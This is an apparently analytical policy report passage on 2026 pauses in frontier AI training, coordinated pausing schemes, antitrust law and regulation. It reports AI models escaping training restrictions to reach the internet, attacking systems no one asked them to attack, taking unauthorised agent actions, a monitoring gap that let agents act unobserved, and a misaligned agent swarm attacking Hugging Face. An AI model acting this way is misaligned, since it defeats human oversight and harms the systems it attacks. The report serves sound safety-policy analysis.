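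Anthropic's delay is the case closest to the early delay that Shevlane and colleagues recommended. Because training hasn't started, there is no checkpoint to steal or contain and no half-finished run to repeat. But nobody can test the model before it is trained, so the developer has to rely on forecasts and results from earlier models. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic would make that judgment itself, and the delay was still in effect in early December.

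Amodei's essay also covers a delay in the full internal deployment of one frontier model and a pause in the general release of new ones, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on the essay, adds that the pause will last until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, since one open route to the model weights could matter more than thousands of minor faults.

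The essay is also the source of Anthropic's 14-day wait, which does not apply to safety research. Amodei wants legislation to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and says Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

A rough calculation shows how little 14 days would slow research. Suppose a new model lets researchers work 30% faster than the old one did. If they have to keep using the old model for 14 days, they fall behind by the amount of work they could do with the new one in

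$$14 \times \frac{0.3}{1.3} \approx 3.2 \text{ days}$$

Using a hypothetical figure of 30%, a 90-day wait would set them back about 21 days. The stronger argument for the wait is that it gives staff time to study a model before it is used to develop its successor. Two weeks is enough for many automated tests, but not for a laboratory trial like the one with novices, which took eight weeks.

In response to StanislavKrym's post, a reader on the forum LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and now be post-training them, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that the company was also moving many researchers to safety work, which is expensive. A third thought that someone inside the company would speak out about a pretence on this scale.

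None of these arguments settles the question, but company records could, by showing whether Anthropic had scheduled a run for November and what the chips were used for instead. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices under an agreement made in October, so it may be able to check.

### Did the halts make anything safer?

The developers repaired real weaknesses. The most direct outside evidence of such weaknesses comes from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, which each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production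 safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

Their review can't show how much the pauses achieved, because it assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose the redactions independently.

OpenAI's own tests are more favourable to Astra. In one, it gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible cyber tasks and planted tempting targets nearby, to see whether the models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their work. Sol went for those targets in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra also refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests that used tricks to avoid a refusal, compared with 59% for Sol. These are large improvements, but the first test was modelled on an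 incident OpenAI already knew about, so Astra may have learned to avoid that particular situation.

A UK government test, however, makes it hard to claim that the summer's work had made the model itself safer overall. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack that nobody had requested in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness, so part of the increase may come from Astra's greater ability, though that would matter little to a victim.

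The September incident is the other evidence against the summer pause. If the new security requirements had worked as intended, a model should not have reached the internet a few weeks later. OpenAI's monitoring did catch the model, though staff were slow to stop the run, so the pause may have improved detection more than containment.

A fair test of the halts would compare incident rates before and after each one. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, so it should have much of the data. The comparison would have to adjust for how much the agents were working, since fewer incidents during a pause would prove nothing, and for better monitoring, which can raise the count even as the danger falls. Until someone publishes such figures, the best-supported conclusion is that the halts gave developers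 time to find and repair faults, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of the risk those repairs removed.

### What the halts cost

OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its president, Greg Brockman, gave one of the few specific figures when he said, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, that the company had paused 25% of its production engineering projects so that engineers could work on security. In the earlier example, 100,000 idle chips cost \$6 million a day, so 11 days would cost \$66 million. The true cost for September could be well above or below that.

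Restricting Astra may also have cost OpenAI sales, because the company initially gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. The company therefore had a strong reason to release the model soon, which makes the restrictions somewhat more impressive.

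In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", but he considers the six-week delay very substantial. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of the lead over Chinese models. The actual loss is probably smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models during the delay.

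Six weeks looks less substantial beside the speed at which Anthropic now works. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If it kept up that speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would still make

$$2 \times \frac{46}{52} \approx 1.8$$

years of progress at the old rate. The delay may buy time for particular repairs, but it offsets only a small part of the acceleration.

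Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's trading is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price, but it suggests that a public company can announce a delay of this size without immediately losing investors' confidence.

### What rivals did in the meantime

Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that uses the releases to mock Amodei's call for restraint. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. If the site's count is right, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic did not cause a general slowdown in releases.

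A model released in October has usually finished most of its training weeks or months earlier, so Google may have made the important decisions before OpenAI's September pause. The releases therefore aren't good evidence of a response to the pauses. Better evidence would be that Google started new training runs sooner, or made them larger, because its competitors had stopped, but companies don't usually publish that information.

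OpenAI and Anthropic also kept releasing models. According to Reuters, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cites a Washington Post report that both companies had kept releasing advanced models while publicly calling for a slower pace. Axios wrote in September that "neither is stopping". Fortune noted that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. A company preparing to sell shares gains from looking responsible, but it also has a strong reason not to delay its products.

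The companies have not claimed to be stopping. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in September that "pacing" does not mean "stopping" and that progress would remain rapid (The Free Press Journal, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). In line with that statement, the companies accepted some delay, fixed the problems they had found and carried on. The sceptics are right that this falls well short of a halt to frontier development, and the cases offer no evidence about whether any company would accept one.

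OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total, not counting the jobs it held back for longer. A competitor that trained throughout would have gained some time, but probably less than a month. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. A company can apparently accept that uncertainty for an 11-day pause, but over six months its rivals' behaviour could determine whether the pause reduces the danger or mainly changes who builds the next model.

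## Should other developers stop as well?

When one developer halts training after a dangerous-capability evaluation, its closest rivals may be only weeks from the same capability. If they keep training, one of them will develop it anyway, perhaps with weaker safeguards. This lowers $r$, the share of the harm that a halt averts, in the decision rule for acting on uncertain evidence. The drop is largest for a careful developer, whose own model was the least likely to do damage.

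Suppose developers A, B and C are all close to a dangerous capability. If the danger is real, A's model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe before better safeguards are ready, while B's and C's have a 10% chance each. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

$$1 - 0.98 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 20.6\%$$

If A alone halts and makes its model completely safe, 19% remains, so the halt averts only about 8% of the risk. With the earlier figures of \$1 trillion for the harm and \$0.5 billion for a halt, A should stop if it thinks the danger is at least 0.64% likely. If all three halt and fix their models, the cost triples but they avert the whole risk, so the break-even probability falls to 0.15%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a joint halt can be worth its cost on much weaker evidence than a halt by A alone.

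Each company still has a reason to carry on while the others stop. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, adds that each may think it is the most careful and so should stay ahead. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all developers to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

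### A scheme for pausing together

The most developed answer is the coordinated pausing scheme that Alaga and Schuett proposed in 2023. It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails a set of evaluations, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, studies why it failed, makes it safer and adds safeguards, ideally with a third party overseeing the investigation.
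5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

During a pause, developers stop development, including fine-tuning and any scheduled training runs. They also stop deployment, since it would make little sense to stop training a model and still release it. They restrict access to similar models already in use, which is impossible if they have published the weights, so Alaga and Schuett want participants to keep the weights of frontier models private. Finally, developers stop publishing related research, because it could help others build the same capability. Alaga and Schuett are less certain whether developers should also stop doing the research.

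The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power.

| Version | Who tells other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who permits a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer, by publishing its results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Contract between developers | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
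| Shared auditor | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | A regulator | The regulator, which can impose fines | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

Alaga and Schuett regard the voluntary version as a stopgap. A contract is stronger, but a company may still break it and accept the penalty rather than lose its lead. They see a shared auditor as close to the best compromise between what is desirable and what companies might accept, and think the law should eventually require pauses. A regulator has democratic authority that a private auditor lacks, but companies may lobby it to be lenient, and legislation takes time.

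Alaga and Schuett acknowledge that they don't set a danger threshold or define a "similar" model. The threshold has to be high, because a pause is so disruptive, yet low enough that dangerous models don't fall below it. They mention architecture, size, training data and computing power as possible criteria for similarity.

The second gap may be harder to fill. Computing power is the easiest criterion to check, so a scheme might cover every model trained with at least half as much as the one that failed. But if training methods become three times as efficient each year, as in an earlier example, then after about seven and a half months a developer could match the failed model with less than half the computing power and fall outside the rule ($3^t = 2$ gives $t \approx 0.63$ years). A definition based on capability would not go out of date this way, but applying it would require testing every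 candidate model.

### One failed test, two versions of the scheme

Suppose developer A is training a model with reinforcement learning when a checkpoint crosses a cyber threshold by breaking into a well-defended simulated network. A's planned run is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developer B is 60% of the way through a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and developer C is near the end of a 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run.

In the voluntary version, A halts its run. Under the scheme, A should publish test results before it releases the model or publishes related research, so it could say nothing for weeks while B and C continue. Suppose A publishes a summary immediately. B runs its own cyber test on its latest checkpoint, scores below its own threshold and carries on. B may have tested honestly, but a model that is 60% trained may cross the threshold later. C stops for two weeks and restarts when the press has lost interest. Outsiders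 can't tell whether B's test was as hard as A's, and A has to decide how long to wait while B overtakes it.

If the developers share an auditor, it runs the test on A's model, tells A to stop and notifies B and C, which it can do without revealing how the attack worked. It then has to decide whether B's and C's models are similar to A's. They are similar in computing power, since B's run is a third larger than A's and C's is a third smaller. They might differ in training data, for instance if C has used very little code. If the auditor counts both as similar, B and C stop training, delay any release of similar models and restrict access to those already in use.

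The auditor then gives B's and C's checkpoints the same test that A's failed. C's checkpoint scores so far below the threshold that the auditor lets C resume training after a week. B's score is close to the threshold, so B, like A, must show that its containment and monitoring work before it can resume.

Alaga and Schuett leave it to the auditor to decide whether B may restart first if it finishes before A. If B goes ahead, A loses ground because its model was the first to fail, but if B has to wait, its schedule depends on how quickly A's engineers work. Judging each company on its own safeguards seems better because it rewards companies that prepared early, though a company might then be slower to submit a model it expects to fail. The auditor would therefore need access to models throughout training, so that developers can't choose when the test takes place.

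No organisation has this authority today. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and OpenAI has promised to, but watching a company's work does not give evaluators the power to halt it or alert its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that companies have not given evaluators as much access as employees, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### Why an agreement to stop might be illegal

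Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits for competition against their harms. They treat a few kinds, such as agreements among competitors to restrict output, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. A court could put a coordinated pause in that category, because the companies would be agreeing to hold back new models.

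Even under the rule of reason, a court might not accept safety as a defence. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. The court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Felstead thinks judges might be more receptive to arguments about catastrophic AI risks, since those risks fall mostly on people outside any transaction. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, class actions and suits by state attorneys general. That prospect alone may deter companies from making an agreement that would survive in court.

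The legal risk depends on the version of the scheme. The voluntary version raises little concern because a company that decides on its own to stop has made no agreement. A contract between developers carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce another's output. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and penalties for leaving, are also evidence of an illegal agreement.

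Alaga and Schuett suggest ways to lower the antitrust risk. A developer can announce a dangerous capability without mentioning its own plans to pause or urging others to pause. A third party can pass on warnings, so that competitors don't exchange sensitive information. Participants should avoid rules on price or output that would let them profit, and should not retaliate against companies that stay out. The law firm Holland & Knight makes a similar distinction in *AI Pacing Agreements*, saying that a court would view companies that fund safety research together but set their own timetables very differently from companies that agree to slow down.

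In the example, A can publish its result and B can decide to stop. But if A phones B and offers to stay paused for as long as B does, both companies have a problem.

Existing antitrust exceptions help only a little. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which covers some joint ventures, offers partial protection. That law is better suited to joint research than to an agreement to stop research. In an earlier Lawfare article, Felstead proposed that the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance placing good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

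The two agencies opened an inquiry into collaborations between competitors in February 2026. In its comment, the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argued that the main test should be whether a collaboration harms consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. Guidance based on this test would help joint safety testing more than a joint halt, because a halt deliberately restricts output.

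Federal guidance also can't stop states or private plaintiffs from suing, so a reliable exemption would have to come from Congress and protect against those suits. To keep companies from using the exemption to hide ordinary collusion, Congress could limit it to pauses that begin after a model fails an independent auditor's test, list the activities that must stop, forbid any discussion of prices or customers, and set an end date. Companies that operate in Europe would still be subject to the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition.

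A law requiring developers to stop would be simpler, because complying with it would not be a conspiracy. Felstead thinks such a law is unlikely in the near term. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January.

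### Who gains from a pause?

A company that is behind might want to trigger a pause so that it can catch up. Alaga and Schuett see this danger when developers use several auditors with different tests, since the company could pick an auditor with a low threshold and fail on purpose. Failing on purpose would be harder with a single auditor and a single test, because a weaker model is less likely to have the dangerous capability. The company would also have to stop its own training, so it would gain mainly from work the pause still allowed, such as buying chips, hiring researchers and improving its methods on small models.

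A leading developer has the opposite temptation, to raise a false alarm, because delaying everyone else's next model would let it sell its existing one for longer. Alaga and Schuett propose transparent evaluations, which outsiders can check, and protection for whistleblowers, since faking an alarm would probably need the help of several teams. The auditor could also repeat any failed test before notifying other developers. That would take days, and a smaller group could stop the riskiest work in the meantime.

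Developers outside the scheme can gain more simply, by continuing to train. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett thought people exaggerated this worry about China. They expected pauses to be short, US export controls to limit Chinese access to advanced chips, and fear of the Communist Party to make Chinese companies reluctant to build frontier language models. The last reason looks weaker now, since ChinaTalk's podcast *ModelTalk* names Zhipu and Moonshot among the Chinese companies still pushing ahead with these models.

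The length of the pause matters most. A four-week pause would use up only a small part of the American lead, which Amodei estimates is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. The podcast discusses an 18-month pause. If only American companies observed it and Chinese companies kept their current pace, the Americans would end up 6 to 12 months behind. That gap is closer to an upper limit, because Chinese developers might slow down a little if they had fewer new American models to learn from.

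### The calls for pacing in 2026

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". According to The AI Daily Brief, more than 1,100 people signed, including Amodei and several companies' chief scientists and co-founders. They asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development deliberately. Critics called the statement naive about China and asked why an industry needed Washington's help to stop work it could stop itself. The incentive problem partly answers the second criticism, because a company that would stop if its rivals did may be unwilling to stop alone.

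Anthropic's research institute had already said roughly this about the company in a 2026 essay, which Felstead quotes. The institute expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if its closest rivals did the same and others could verify it. It also said that for a pause to be credible, its terms must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Alaga and Schuett largely leave open what would trigger or lift a pause, but they offer several options for who would adjudicate.

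On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they could check training as well as finished models and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents as misaligned as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

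Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn from such weak models how more powerful ones might go wrong. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

Amodei's second step comes closest to coordinated pausing. As Holland & Knight describes it, developers could agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate would have to pass specified alignment checks before further development or deployment. Developers could also agree to limit the computing power used in a training run, the kind of training, or the use of AI to improve AI. Checkpoints would not slow harmless progress, but the tests they depend on can miss a capability. Limits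 on computing power are easier to verify, but they would slow even models that nobody had found dangerous. Amodei acknowledged that some of this might need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions".

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right", but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would not help much if the danger arises during training or internal deployment. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, had disagreed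 with the idea two days before the essay, according to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*.

The companies have agreed to be monitored, a comparatively small concession, but they have not published a shared threshold or promised to stop when a competitor's model fails a test. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that even the evaluators will achieve much. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties.

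### China and the problem of checking

According to *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion article in The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan for China has four levels, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he considers unlikely. He also wants tighter export controls on chips so that democracies keep a large enough lead to slow down safely.

The article objects that the plan would have the United States slow down and widen its lead at the same time. It cites a mathematical model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Depending on how the players weigh winning against losing control, both may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The model implies that the laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid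 of a catastrophe, but not when its chips are cut off. If that is right, sharing evidence about dangerous test results could do more to bring about a joint pause than export controls. Chips still affect how fast a laggard can sprint, so the controls may slow it down even if they don't persuade it to stop.

The first official responses were discouraging. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and said that whoever wins AI wins. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Later in September, however, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei applauded. A hotline could carry the warning in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but it wouldn't oblige anyone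 to act on it.

Neither country is likely to stop without a way to check on the other. The New Indian Express reports that the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them reliably from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites can count. From outside, though, a data centre used to train a more powerful model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions.

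The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent the creation of superintelligence for now, published a draft treaty in 2025 that tries to solve this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor smaller ones. Members would track AI chips, keep all but small clusters in monitored facilities, and verify how the chips are used. The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify.

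Inspectors can count chips and data centres, unlike capabilities, because they are physical objects. The drawback is that the limit applies regardless of test results. The treaty would forbid the 200-billion-weight model in the example at the start even if it passed every evaluation, because it needed 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times the limit.

The ban on research follows from the same arithmetic. If training efficiency kept tripling each year, a developer could build that model within the limit after about 2.6 years, since $3^{2.6} \approx 18$. But research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a few people can do some of it with ordinary computers. MIRI accepts that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist. The treaty is also far more than most cases of a single dangerous test result would need, though its methods for verifying chip use could support a shorter pause.

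### The case against slowing down together

Opponents of coordinated slowing usually accept that AI has risks but distrust the people who would control the pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that established companies would benefit, because newcomers can't afford the compliance work and the rules might also weaken freely available models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, Amodei's suggested evaluator, because of its alleged indirect funding and personal links to Anthropic's leadership. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video start-up, as saying that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could shut it down.

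The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) also points to past warnings about AI. In 2019, when Amodei was OpenAI's research director, the company withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because it feared people would use it for fake news and spam. The model now looks primitive, and the feared harms did not stop later systems from helping with medicine and mathematics. The article concludes that politicians should demand evidence before they restrict an industry, and that an international body might import foreign limits on what AI systems may say. It supports making systems safer but opposes letting governments decide how fast people may innovate.

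These arguments are strong against an open-ended agreement in which the leading companies set everyone's speed, but weaker against a short pause after a failed test. A failed test provides the kind of specific evidence that The Blaze asks for, and the leading companies would be the first to stop. The GPT-2 case does show how a false alarm can damage later warnings, which also worries Alaga and Schuett. That risk is a good reason to keep the threshold high and to publish enough of the evidence for others to judge it.

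The complaint about newcomers also conflicts with the complaint about outsiders. A pause that binds only the leading companies lets smaller and foreign ones gain ground, while a pause that binds everyone looks more like a cartel. A scheme that covers any company, large or small, whose model reaches the threshold would treat competitors more fairly than one that covers only a list of members. But the developers would need a government to bind companies that never agreed to join.

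## What can governments require or forbid under current law?

Governments can require developers to pause even if they never agreed to do so, but as of early December 2026 few have laws for this. Neither the European Union nor the United States has given any authority clear power to stop a training run because an evaluation found a dangerous capability. The EU can restrict or recall a model that a company sells there. The US federal government relies mostly on voluntary arrangements, while several states require developers to publish their safety policies and report certain incidents.

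| | Must a developer report a dangerous test result? | Can an authority block a release? | Can it stop a training run? | Does the law reach internal deployment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, in a report due around the time of release | It can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | No explicit power | Partly, and the extent is unclear |
| US federal government | No | No general power, but export controls took two models offline in June 2026 | No explicit power | Not in general, but the export controls covered a company's foreign staff |
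| California | Yes, in summaries: at release, and about every three months for internal use | No | No, but a developer must follow its own published policy | Yes |
| China | No specific duty | Yes, for services to the public | No specific power | Mostly not |
| United Kingdom | No | No | No | No |

### Incidents and test results

Most reporting deadlines apply to incidents, in which a model has caused harm or its developer has lost control of it, rather than to dangerous capabilities that a developer finds in a test.

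California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

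A model's deception can count as a reportable incident even if it hurts nobody, but not if it happens in a test designed to bring it out. A developer that finds its model could guide a novice through making a pathogen has no incident to report, because none of the four events has happened. OpenAI's September case, in which a model got around its internet restrictions during training, would count only if the model had deceived the company and the episode showed a higher risk of catastrophe.

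The deadlines for incidents are short:

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |
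| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety incident | 72 hours |

Under the Code, the time limit starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. In California, the ordinary report goes to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that the state may share the report with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but that the report is exempt from public-records requests. Other developers therefore have no right to see it, and the law does not give competitors the warning that Alaga and Schuett's scheme needs.

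One reason to treat test results differently is that developers run many tests and often get unclear results, so a duty to report every worrying score within a day could discourage thorough testing. But a test result is often the only warning before anyone is hurt. A duty to report only when a model crosses a threshold the developer has already published would avoid most false alarms.

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill pending in the US House of Representatives, would leave the same gap. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

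### The European Union

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can add smaller ones. The 200-billion-weight example model from the start took 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it would fall under these rules. It would not count as a frontier model in California, where the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, the EU rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any current US state law.

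Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice may therefore be due before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the same duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

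The safety and security chapter comes closer to a halt rule than anything else in the laws compared here. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take appropriate measures before it proceeds, such as adding safeguards or holding back the model, and then reassess the risks. The risks every signatory must assess include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

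However, the developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The frontier safety policies have the same weakness, though a European developer has less freedom to interpret the criteria in its own favour. It must send them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and the office can challenge them.

A signatory must include a dangerous test result in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it puts the model on the market. The report covers the risk assessment, the evaluations and the reasons for judging the risks acceptable. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version. The office may therefore not see the complete evidence about a dangerous capability until after customers have started using the model.

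The Commission does not approve models in advance, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, including by accessing the source code. If its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce that risk. Article 93 also lets it require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

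A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion. A fine that large could affect a decision about training or release, unlike some other penalties in this field.

The Commission's power over a model still in training is less clear. Article 93 does not mention training runs, and Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The Commission could reply that Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and its guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with the large pretraining run. A developer that plans to sell the model in Europe would be unwise to ignore this argument, but it would have a reasonable case if it contested an order to stop training.

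Internal deployment raises a similar problem. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, a company's own model is exempt under certain conditions if the company uses it purely for internal processes, but models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. The Code covers the use of a model as well as its release. But the Commission would struggle to apply any of this to a US company that never offers the model in Europe, because the duties fall on companies that place models on the European market.

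### Voluntary review in the United States

The main federal text is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It directed several agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and the government can choose those partners together.

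The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models count as covered frontier models. The tests measure only advanced cyber capabilities, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and still not be covered. The government can evaluate biology through other channels, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body. CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already had, but these agreements are also voluntary.

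The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing them. Agencies keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

Outsiders can't check what is supposed to happen under the voluntary framework after a bad result. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that the government met the leading AI companies at the White House in early August but kept the rulebook from the public. In a letter dated 9 September, a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense because a developer could train a model to do badly on them, but it is less clear why the procedure that follows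 a test must also be secret.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", including for biological, chemical and cyber risks
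- have an internal team check that the controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- give an independent committee of its board oversight of the whole system.

The accord is broader than the June order because it covers training and biology. But it sets no capability threshold and doesn't require companies to tell the government about a result. The board committee must make sure the company fixes any problem, though the company decides what counts as a fix. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

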